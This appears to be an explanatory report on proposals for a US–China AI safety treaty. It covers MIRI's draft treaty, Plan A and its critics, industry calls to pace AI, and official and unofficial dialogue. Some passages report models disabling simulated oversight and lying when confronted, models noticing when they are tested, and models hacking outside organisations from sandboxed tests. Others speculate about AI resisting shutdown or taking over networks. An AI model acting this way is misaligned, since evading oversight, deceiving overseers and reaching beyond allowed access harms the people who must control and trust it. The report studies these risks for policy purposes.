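# An international AI safety treaty, China, and unofficial US–China dialogue

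## What an AI safety treaty would be, and who is talking to whom

An international AI safety treaty would be a written agreement in which states accept binding limits on the most capable artificial intelligence, or on how companies and governments develop it. No such treaty exists. Proposals for one nearly always focus on the United States and China, because companies in those two countries build most of the leading systems, and a limit that either country ignored would achieve little. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for defusing serious incidents. The two governments have no agreement to limit what their companies may build. Other contacts between the two countries take place at meetings of scientists, retired officials and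 policy experts who speak only for themselves.

### The systems in question

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write computer code, summarise a contract and answer a chemistry question, whereas older AI did a single job such as recognising faces. The frontier moves quickly, so treaty drafters need a measure that will still identify the most capable systems in five years' time, rather than a list of today's models.

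Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. No developer has announced such a system, though several describe building one as their goal. Since September 2026, the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean artificial intelligence in general. Berkowitz reported that, according to the White House, Beijing agreed to use the term as well. The new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore a set of talks about AI in general, and neither side takes a position on superintelligence in the researchers' sense by using that name.

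Developers build these systems by deep learning. They run enormous amounts of text, images and other data through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections, called weights, whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes a great deal of computing, which requires buildings, electricity and chips that an outsider might be able to count. Because the system learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, developers cannot fully predict what it will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence survey that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023, stresses this unpredictability.

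The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. AI chips are processors that do many of these operations at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and analysts often express a stock of mixed chips in "H100-equivalents", after one of Nvidia's chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in the kind of arithmetic common in training. At 40% of that speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 10,000 H100s about a month.

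US export controls restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In November 2026, the best chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Commerce Department had just tightened the rules again to cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. The two governments had still not settled their dispute over chips when their presidents met in Shenzhen that month, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

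Controls on chips do nothing about models that are already public. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues say these models benefit research and users with little money. They also point out that users can remove the safeguards more easily, that the models can run where no one is monitoring them, and that nobody can recall them after release. A treaty could therefore forbid new releases but could not withdraw models that are already out.

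### The two dangers

The fears behind the treaty proposals are older than the current diplomacy. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The two Chinese signatures show that some prominent scientists there share the worry, but they are weak evidence of the government's position.

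An agreement could target either of two different dangers. One is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They say a system would need the ability to undermine human oversight and a tendency to use that ability, and someone would have to deploy it where it had enough access to do harm, such as in a power grid or a cloud computing platform.

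A machine might have such a tendency because someone instructed it to behave that way. The more common worry is misalignment, where a system picks up a goal its makers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same spot during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This mistake is harmless in a game, but a far more capable system with an unintended goal might hide what it was doing or resist being switched off, because discovery or shutdown would interfere with that goal.

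The evidence for this is mixed and has changed within the year. In laboratory tests, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then produced false statements when researchers confronted them. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes any test result less reliable. But these set-ups were artificial, and Bengio and colleagues found that the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control. They reported that experts disagree widely about whether future systems could. Some experts take human extinction seriously as an outcome, while others find any loss of control implausible.

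The incidents of 2026 cast some doubt on the older judgement. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked outside organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. All of these incidents were recoverable, so they fall well short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. But the models did reach outside systems from test environments that should have been sealed.

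The other danger is misuse, where a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues had firmer evidence for this danger. Criminals and groups associated with states were already using AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They were less certain about biological weapons. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. It remained unclear how much the practical difficulty of laboratory work would still hinder a novice who had that help.

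A treaty to prevent loss of control would need different rules from one to prevent misuse. The natural remedy for loss of control is to limit the training of the most powerful systems, which would affect a handful of large companies. Misuse can happen with much less advanced models. Preventing it requires safeguards on released models, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and police work against non-state actors such as criminals or terrorists.

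Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait for proof, the harm may already have happened. Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chaired the report, thinks the balance between these risks has shifted. He told Transformer in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

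### Treaties and political commitments

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. A state that joins one must carry it out in good faith. A government usually joins by signing the treaty and later ratifying it, and signature alone does not normally bind the country to the terms. In the United States, ratifying anything the president submits as a treaty requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

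A political commitment is a public but legally non-binding promise between governments. It can be a joint declaration or two press releases that roughly agree. The US–China arrangement of September 2026 took the second form. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that each government published its own account, and that China's was one page long and gave little detail.

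The legal difference between a treaty and a political commitment is easy to overstate, because no world police force enforces treaties and presidents have pulled the United States out of several. A treaty takes longer to make than a political commitment, but its main advantages are that it is more precise and harder to drop. The parties must write down what they have agreed, legislatures examine it, and if a government breaks its word, everyone can read what it promised.

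A binding treaty does not always include verification, meaning a way of checking compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty of 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to decide whether to include verification. They would also have to decide whether to limit the size of training runs, limit the number of chips in one place, or set "red lines", which are specific capabilities or behaviours that all parties agree to forbid, such as AI systems copying themselves without permission.

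### What governments have already signed

The first and broadest political commitment was the Bletchley Declaration, agreed in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park in England by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. The signatories recognised that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", including misuse and problems of control, and promised to work together to understand them. They set no limit on what anyone could build and created no body to check on developers.

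The Declaration's most durable product is probably the International AI Safety Report, now in its second edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated members of its advisory panel. Many American researchers still contributed to the report. By design, the report recommends no policies.

A binding treaty on AI already exists, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than AI safety. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Parties undertake to keep the use of AI consistent with those principles. The convention excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and largely excludes research on systems that are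 not yet in use, which is where frontier development happens. The United States signed it under President Biden but has not ratified it, and China has not signed. Even if both countries ratified it, no company in either would have to stop or shrink a training run.

In September 2026, twenty countries and the EU asked the United Nations for a watchdog with the power to verify compliance, according to *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (Linford, 2026). Neither the United States nor China joined the request.

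### Who is talking to whom

Diplomats sort international talks into "tracks" by who takes part. Track I talks are official, between people who can speak for their governments. American and Chinese officials held Track I talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* treats this mismatch as a lesson for later rounds. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a security policy centre at Tsinghua University, traces the current official dialogue to a meeting of the two presidents in Beijing in May 2026.

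Track 1.5 dialogues bring together serving officials and outside experts. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes one held in Beijing in August 2026, the third in a series that began in 2023. People from Chinese government agencies and think tanks met an American group that included the Asia Society, a New York non-profit. The agenda included AI, trade and political trust.

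Track II dialogue is unofficial, and its participants are scholars, scientists, company researchers and former officials. None of them can commit a government to anything, which is a limitation, but it also lets a retired general or a professor suggest ideas that a serving diplomat could not raise without seeming to offer a concession. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), in which senior Chinese and Western AI scientists have met since 2023, are a Track II series.

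The main events so far, official and unofficial, are these:

- October 2023: Chinese and Western scientists hold the first IDAIS meeting, in England.
- November 2023: the United States, China and 26 other countries, with the EU, agree the Bletchley Declaration.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials discuss AI in Geneva.
- September 2024: the Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature.
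- November 2024: Presidents Biden and Xi affirm that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- May 2026: Presidents Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI.
- September 2026: the two governments announce an incident channel after a summit in Washington.
- November 2026: Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

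People who follow these talks hold four main positions on what should come next. Some want the United States and China to sign a treaty that halts or slows frontier AI, aimed chiefly at superintelligence. Others would settle for narrow agreements on dangers that both governments already have reason to fear, such as terrorists using AI. A third group wants rules for every state, through either global red lines or the international arrangements China has proposed. The fourth wants the United States to protect its lead and accept no limits, or at least to agree on terms with its allies before approaching China. Much of their disagreement is about facts: whether the unofficial meetings change what governments do, whether China's government fears the same dangers and would keep an agreement, whether either side could detect cheating by the other, and how much a country would lose by limiting its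 own AI development.

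## A US–China treaty to halt or slow frontier AI

Supporters of a binding treaty start by arguing that if a company in California built a superintelligence and lost control of it, people in Shanghai would be no safer than people in San Francisco, and that the same would hold if the company were Chinese. A government that accepts this cannot protect its population by regulating only its own companies. It also has little to gain from building superintelligence first, since the country that did so would be in as much danger as every other.

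Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put rough numbers on this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, some other developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A lasting halt therefore has to cover the whole world, and they think only the United States and China together have the influence to arrange one. The two countries could offer security and access to AI infrastructure to states that joined, and impose sanctions on states that didn't.

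Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance that superintelligence would be fatal is enough to justify a halt, because regulators of nuclear power and other dangerous industries act on risks hundreds of times smaller. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the AI researchers who answered put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. A halt would also reduce misuse and mass unemployment, so a government might sign a treaty even if it doesn't fear misalignment.

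The argument is weak because it persuades only a government that expects a superintelligence to escape its makers' control. A government that trusts its own scientists to keep control would see superintelligence as a prize rather than a shared disaster, and would have a strong reason to race. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. They wrote their treaty so that a text would be ready if leaders changed their minds.

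### The MIRI draft treaty

MIRI released the draft in November 2025, and Scher and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026. The paper contains a full legal text with commentary and gives an arms control precedent for most of the articles. In Article I, each state promises not to build superintelligence, to stop anyone on its territory from building it, and to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to prevent it elsewhere. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the working limits apply to the computing power, chips and new research ideas that developers need.

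Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It separately caps post-training, which is further training of an existing model, at 10^23 FLOP.

| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 18 days |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | 18 days to 5 years |
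| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than 6 months |
| Any run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than 5 years |

The times in the table follow from the speed of the chips. One H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so 16 of them could in theory perform about 1.58 × 10^16. Real training runs use only part of that capacity, and at 40% utilisation the rate falls to 6.3 × 10^15. At that rate, a run of 10^22 operations takes about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days. A run of 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, or about five years. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which double the speed.

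Anyone could keep a cluster of up to 16 H100s without monitoring. A cluster that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few hobbyists would own one. A single banned training run would take years on it, compared with three days on a company's 10,000 H100s.

These limits would constrain developers immediately. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Companies could keep running those models, so the draft also caps post-training to prohibit anyone from making them much stronger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities than its training compute, but nobody can reliably predict those capabilities before training. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit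 below what states already possess.

Article V would give states 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, place it in a declared facility and enter it in a register, which they would then update every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Article VI would track new chips from the factory onwards and create a presumption against selling any to countries outside the treaty. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would help show whether the chips were running existing models or training forbidden ones.

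The restrictions on research are likely to be the most contentious part. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by roughly a factor of three each year. If 16 chips is the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored today, at that pace the safe size in three years would be less than one chip, and inspectors would have to begin monitoring home computers. Article VIII therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways of spreading a training run across unmonitored sites, and on faster AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal.

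To enforce this, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in each other's countries, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, but they admit that a few people with a new idea and ordinary hardware would be much harder to spot. American law is also uncertain. Since 1946 the United States has treated some nuclear research as secret from the moment anyone produces it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. A 1979 case over a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb might have settled the question, but the government dropped it.

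The Executive Council would begin with the United States and China as its only members, though they could admit others, and it would make new decisions only when they agreed. It would appoint the head of a technical body that does the daily work, and either country could veto that body's decisions. In an emergency the head could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Requiring agreement makes it easier to imagine both governments signing, because neither would have to accept a rule it opposed. But either could also block changes to the limits during a dispute. If research continued despite the bans, a ceiling fixed in FLOP would become less effective each year it wasn't lowered.

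Unanimity could also hinder challenge inspections, which are visits to a site where one state suspects another of cheating. Scher and colleagues model them on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it. But Article III of their draft has the Executive Council approve the inspections, and taken alone, that wording would let Washington or Beijing block a visit to its own territory. Each state could still get information without the Council, from its own satellites and intelligence services or from whistleblowers, whom the draft protects if they report hidden chips or secret training runs.

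Taiwan is a further complication, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into AI chips, and Beijing regards the island as part of China. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement for AI similar to one in nuclear policy. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

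A state that stayed outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions. If it kept working towards superintelligence, members could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. The authors compare the danger from a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange, which suggests they would accept drastic measures to prevent one. The halt has no set end date. It would last until alignment research had a record of success going back years, which could take decades.

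Scher and colleagues judged their design technically sufficient if states adopted it at once, but AI has advanced since. They assumed that the models of August 2025 were too weak to do much AI research themselves, so a treaty could control training and interfere much less with the running of existing models. Once models could substantially automate AI development, a treaty would also have to control how people used them, which is far more invasive. A year later Dario Amodei (2026), who is well placed to know as chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, the draft by Scher and colleagues already needs the stronger controls they hoped to avoid.

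### ControlAI and the 20-year moratorium

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, makes a similar proposal on different grounds. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, proposes that nobody develop superintelligence for 20 years. The argument for a ban rather than ordinary regulation is that regulators license a product by setting conditions for its safe use, and nobody can set those conditions for a machine that nobody knows how to control.

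Under the plan, each country would first outlaw attempts to build superintelligence, along with AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of the computers they run on. A treaty would then keep those national laws from collapsing as soon as a rival ignored them. It would also create an international laboratory where member states did the most advanced research jointly. No one would try to build much more powerful AI under human control until these steps were complete.

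Legislators can work on national laws without waiting for Beijing. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. But supporting regulation is very different from supporting a 20-year moratorium, so their backing is little indication of how many would vote for one.

### Plan A: slow down until 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes less than either ban. The project is a non-profit best known for *AI 2027*, a story about how a race to superintelligence might end in disaster. Its new scenario, "Plan A", is also told as a step-by-step story, but its authors call it "a recommendation, not a prediction". They don't believe anyone can put off superintelligence permanently, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). They want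 it to arrive in 2040, when the world might be ready. In their scenario, it would otherwise arrive in 2030.

AI becomes the central issue of the 2028 American election, as voters worry about their jobs and about machines that design their successors. In 2029 the United States and China make a deal. From 2030 to 2035 the parties hold AI at about the level of the best human experts, and they continue the pause until 2040 while researchers work on alignment. Then they let AI progress to superintelligence.

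The deal is meant mainly to gain time. It forbids an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and improve themselves faster than people can follow. It also ends most secrecy. Companies may look for new algorithms but must publish what they find, and an international Consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use.

Under Plan A, the parties let computing power grow enormously and spread it more widely. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States has about 80% of the world's computing power before the deal, China 8% and everyone else 12%. By 2040 the United States has 35% of the active stock, China 20% and the rest of the world 45%. This is a large concession by Washington, and Beijing might therefore find Plan A more attractive than a treaty that froze the American lead in place.

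The progress is reversible because each country could destroy the other's computing power. The United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving an encrypted "continue" message from China, and Chinese chips would need the same message from the United States. If one country broke the deal, the other would cut off the messages and destroy the data centres. Chip factories and robot-run industry would go into special zones that the rival could also destroy. This proposal is called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

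They call Plan A the least bad plan they know of and "plausible enough to aim for". Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the present race continues. On that view, Plan A can be worth trying even if it is fragile, as long as it is better than continuing the race.

The scenario also sketches a longer halt called Plan S. In the AI Futures Project's announcement thread, one of the scenario's authors said that Plan S "might even be better". A colleague at Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, preferred either a halt of more than 25 years or tight limits on the supply of chips. The people who made Plan A therefore disagree about whether to restrict software or hardware.

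### What happens if the pause breaks

That disagreement matters because of an objection from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, which argues that Plan A allows a dangerous build-up of hardware. The deal holds software back from about 2030, but the stock of computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Anyone who decides to break the agreement could use that hardware.

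The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times more computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. With a hundredfold increase, an explosion that began in 2033 would therefore run 25 times faster than one that began in 2030. One that began in 2040 would run about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and about a day in 2040. The banned algorithms make this worse because companies have published them, so a cheat could start using them all at once.

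Forethought concludes that the pause becomes unstable, because a single secret project could have superintelligence within a week, and a government that fears a rival has such a project is tempted to move first. It also concludes that if the pause breaks, the race that follows is more dangerous than the one Plan A was supposed to prevent. A faster race adds almost no risk in the eyes of someone who already thinks the race is 99% likely to kill everyone, but someone who puts the danger at 10%, and doubts that an intelligence explosion would happen without the extra hardware, could conclude that Plan A creates the disaster.

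The plan was written with this problem in mind and relies on the threat to destroy data centres to address it. Forethought doubts the threat for three reasons. First, cheating would have to be detected within hours, because after a few days the intelligence explosion might be over, or the cheating country might have copied its new system to safety. Second, the data centres would have to be destroyed just as quickly, in a country that had prepared for the attack. Third, the other country would have to carry out its threat.

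The last of these is the most damaging, since better engineering can't solve it. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because an attack would bring one in return. If the United States cheated on Plan A and China destroyed the American data centres in response, the United States would destroy China's. Both countries would also lose their chip factories and automated industry, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The attack would not improve China's position in the race, because the United States keeps ten times as much computing power in safe storage as China does. A Chinese leader, and every successor, would have to believe very strongly in the danger of a runaway AI to order it.

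Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for a human decision. This would make the threat more credible, but it would be hard to reconcile with Trump and Xi's reported agreement in Shenzhen about keeping humans in military decisions.

Forethought instead leans towards stopping the construction of chips and factories while letting software advance slowly. A country that cheated would then have less to gain. It would also be easier to change course, because governments could build more hardware later but would be reluctant to destroy hardware they had already built. Forethought acknowledges the serious drawback that large models that reason in readable text are probably easier to supervise than small, highly optimised ones whose reasoning nobody can read.

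The plan's defenders argue, reasonably, for letting the hardware grow, because a hidden project with 100,000 chips would be too small to matter much if the legal stock were vast, but could be decisive if the world had dismantled its chip industry. They also defend publishing the research. A critic in the announcement thread argued that open publication would help somebody find an algorithm so efficient that it needed no large data centre, which would make limits on data centres useless. An author replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to tighter rules if the political will appeared. These arguments don't settle Forethought's question about whether a leader would carry out the threat.

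The MIRI draft partly addresses the same problem in advance. It restricts research, which should leave fewer banned algorithms ready to use, and it lets the Executive Council cap yearly AI chip production to prevent stockpiling. Existing chips would stay in use, however, and Scher and colleagues admit that a country that openly abandoned the treaty might move quickly. They accepted that risk so that people could keep using the AI they already have.

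Forethought also worries that if Plan A collapsed, China would be far better placed to win than it is today, because the plan gives China a much larger share of computing power and full access to the best algorithms. Forethought says it is sympathetic to Plan A overall, though, because it thinks the plan reduces the danger from runaway AI by more than it raises the danger of Chinese dominance.

### Support from inside the industry

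Support for slowing down has grown among the people who build frontier AI, though very few of them have asked for a treaty. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The letter says that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to "pace" the work is a good way to deal with them. It asks the US government to build that option through international coordination, but it leaves open whether the option should be used and does not commit any government to a limit. IFP makes a more specific recommendation about China, that Washington use the official AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of checking compliance.

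Amodei went further in September 2026. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His reasons were how quickly AI was contributing to its own development and the incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked another company. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

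His plan has three steps. First, AI companies give outside evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of whether its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. China is involved only in the third step, when the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible" and take the problem of verification seriously.

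This is a request for talks, without a proposed treaty text or numerical limit. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Most of the second essay concerns American legislation. He proposes risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement, and broader rules on the pace of the frontier. The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, whereas MIRI wants to wait decades.

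Critics have raised two main objections to the essays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters because Amodei's rejection of a pause depends partly on his belief that companies can build AI safely. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser says it is unrealistic to expect China to join talks after calling it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The adviser cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made people less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but concedes that it studied the public, not political leaders. Beijing still agreed to the incident channel in the same month, so Amodei's language evidently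 didn't prevent that step. Asking China to slow down while denying it the best chips is probably the larger obstacle.

At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders made a similar proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested using a metric called perplexity to measure this. They addressed the proposal to AI companies, so the resulting agreement would not be a treaty either.

The bill in Congress closest to MIRI's proposed halt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it, and as domestic law it could not bind China. By November, Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds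 better AI.

Other members of Congress have concentrated on licensing and testing. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in early December. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The bills would therefore control which systems American companies may deploy, but none is a treaty with Beijing.

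If Scher and colleagues are right that an American pause gains only six months, laws like these achieve little without China. Some supporters of a treaty now doubt that estimate. In Plan A the deal with China comes before serious American regulation, but Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox in a podcast interview that he would now reverse the order. The United States would regulate first, perhaps by requiring companies to use 80% of their computing to serve customers and only 20% for research, and would then invite China to do the same. He would start with the United States because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise argues that Chinese companies would slow down if their American competitors had weaker models. *America First*, a newsletter essay, asks whether the United States could pace AI without any agreement, since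 its author believes no other country can produce a frontier model.

If they are right, the United States could start slowing down without waiting for China, and a treaty would be the second step. This would work only as long as Chinese developers kept following American ones. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that China already had a domestic supply chain producing some notable AI chips. A long American slowdown would give Chinese companies the time and motive to stop following, and the United States would then need a treaty.

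## Narrow agreements on shared dangers, and the official talks so far

Many people who have negotiated with Chinese officials or study China professionally think a treaty on frontier AI is out of reach for now. They would settle for the two governments sharing what they know about dangers neither wants, such as a terrorist group using AI to make a pathogen or attack a power grid, with each deciding for itself how to respond. This is the position closest to what Washington and Beijing have done, so the official record since 2024 gives some idea of how far such cooperation can go.

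### Comparing notes without a bargain

In a July 2026 commentary for Brookings, the Washington think tank, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argued that specialists from US and Chinese government agencies should meet regularly to compare how they test models and how they reduce the risks they find. They would start with three risks: AI that makes cyberattacks easier, AI that helps someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable AI that damages critical infrastructure, for instance by writing defective code. They think the two countries should not aim for a binding treaty, "or even shared norms".

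Under this proposal, neither side's actions depend on the other's, whereas in arms control a country scraps missiles because its rival is doing the same. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite with approval, calls the approach "parallel". For example, the United States might describe a way to test whether a model can help design a toxin, and China might adopt the test because it doesn't want such a model available in China either. The approach requires no verification because neither government has to rely on the other's word.

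The same feature is also a weakness, because parallel action can only produce steps that each country would be willing to take alone. Each would probably be willing to test models for help with biological weapons, but a government that fears falling behind probably wouldn't slow down all frontier development without knowing that its rival was slowing down too. The approach therefore does little about the danger that worries Scher and colleagues most.

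Some supporters of official talks want more from them. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks they should aim for agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hoped for a crisis management mechanism with red lines on matters such as AI cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both men were asking too much of the next phase. Less than three months later, the two governments agreed to an incident channel, which was part of what Triolo had described, but without red lines.

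Several Chinese scholars hold a similar view. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, collects what they published around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, and a way of communicating about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed many of the same subjects but said China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States defined alone. Cai also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models. These scholars don't speak for their government, but their agenda overlaps considerably with the American one.

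### A poll of former officials and Track II participants

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, published a poll of 13 people in September 2026 on what official talks could achieve. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other six were involved in Track II work on AI safety. Each person rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks would make real progress, given the many ways US–China talks go wrong. Value meant how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

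Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it would happen. The former officials gave only two topics a feasibility above 50%, which on a five-point scale presumably means above the midpoint. These were nuclear risk, where the governments already had a statement to build on, and using new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The Track II participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic and saw the topics as more urgent.

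Kimmel then looked at feasibility and value together, and four topics came out ahead:

- AI models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Kimmel recommends a working group that begins with the first three, because specialists can discuss these threats in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally coincide.

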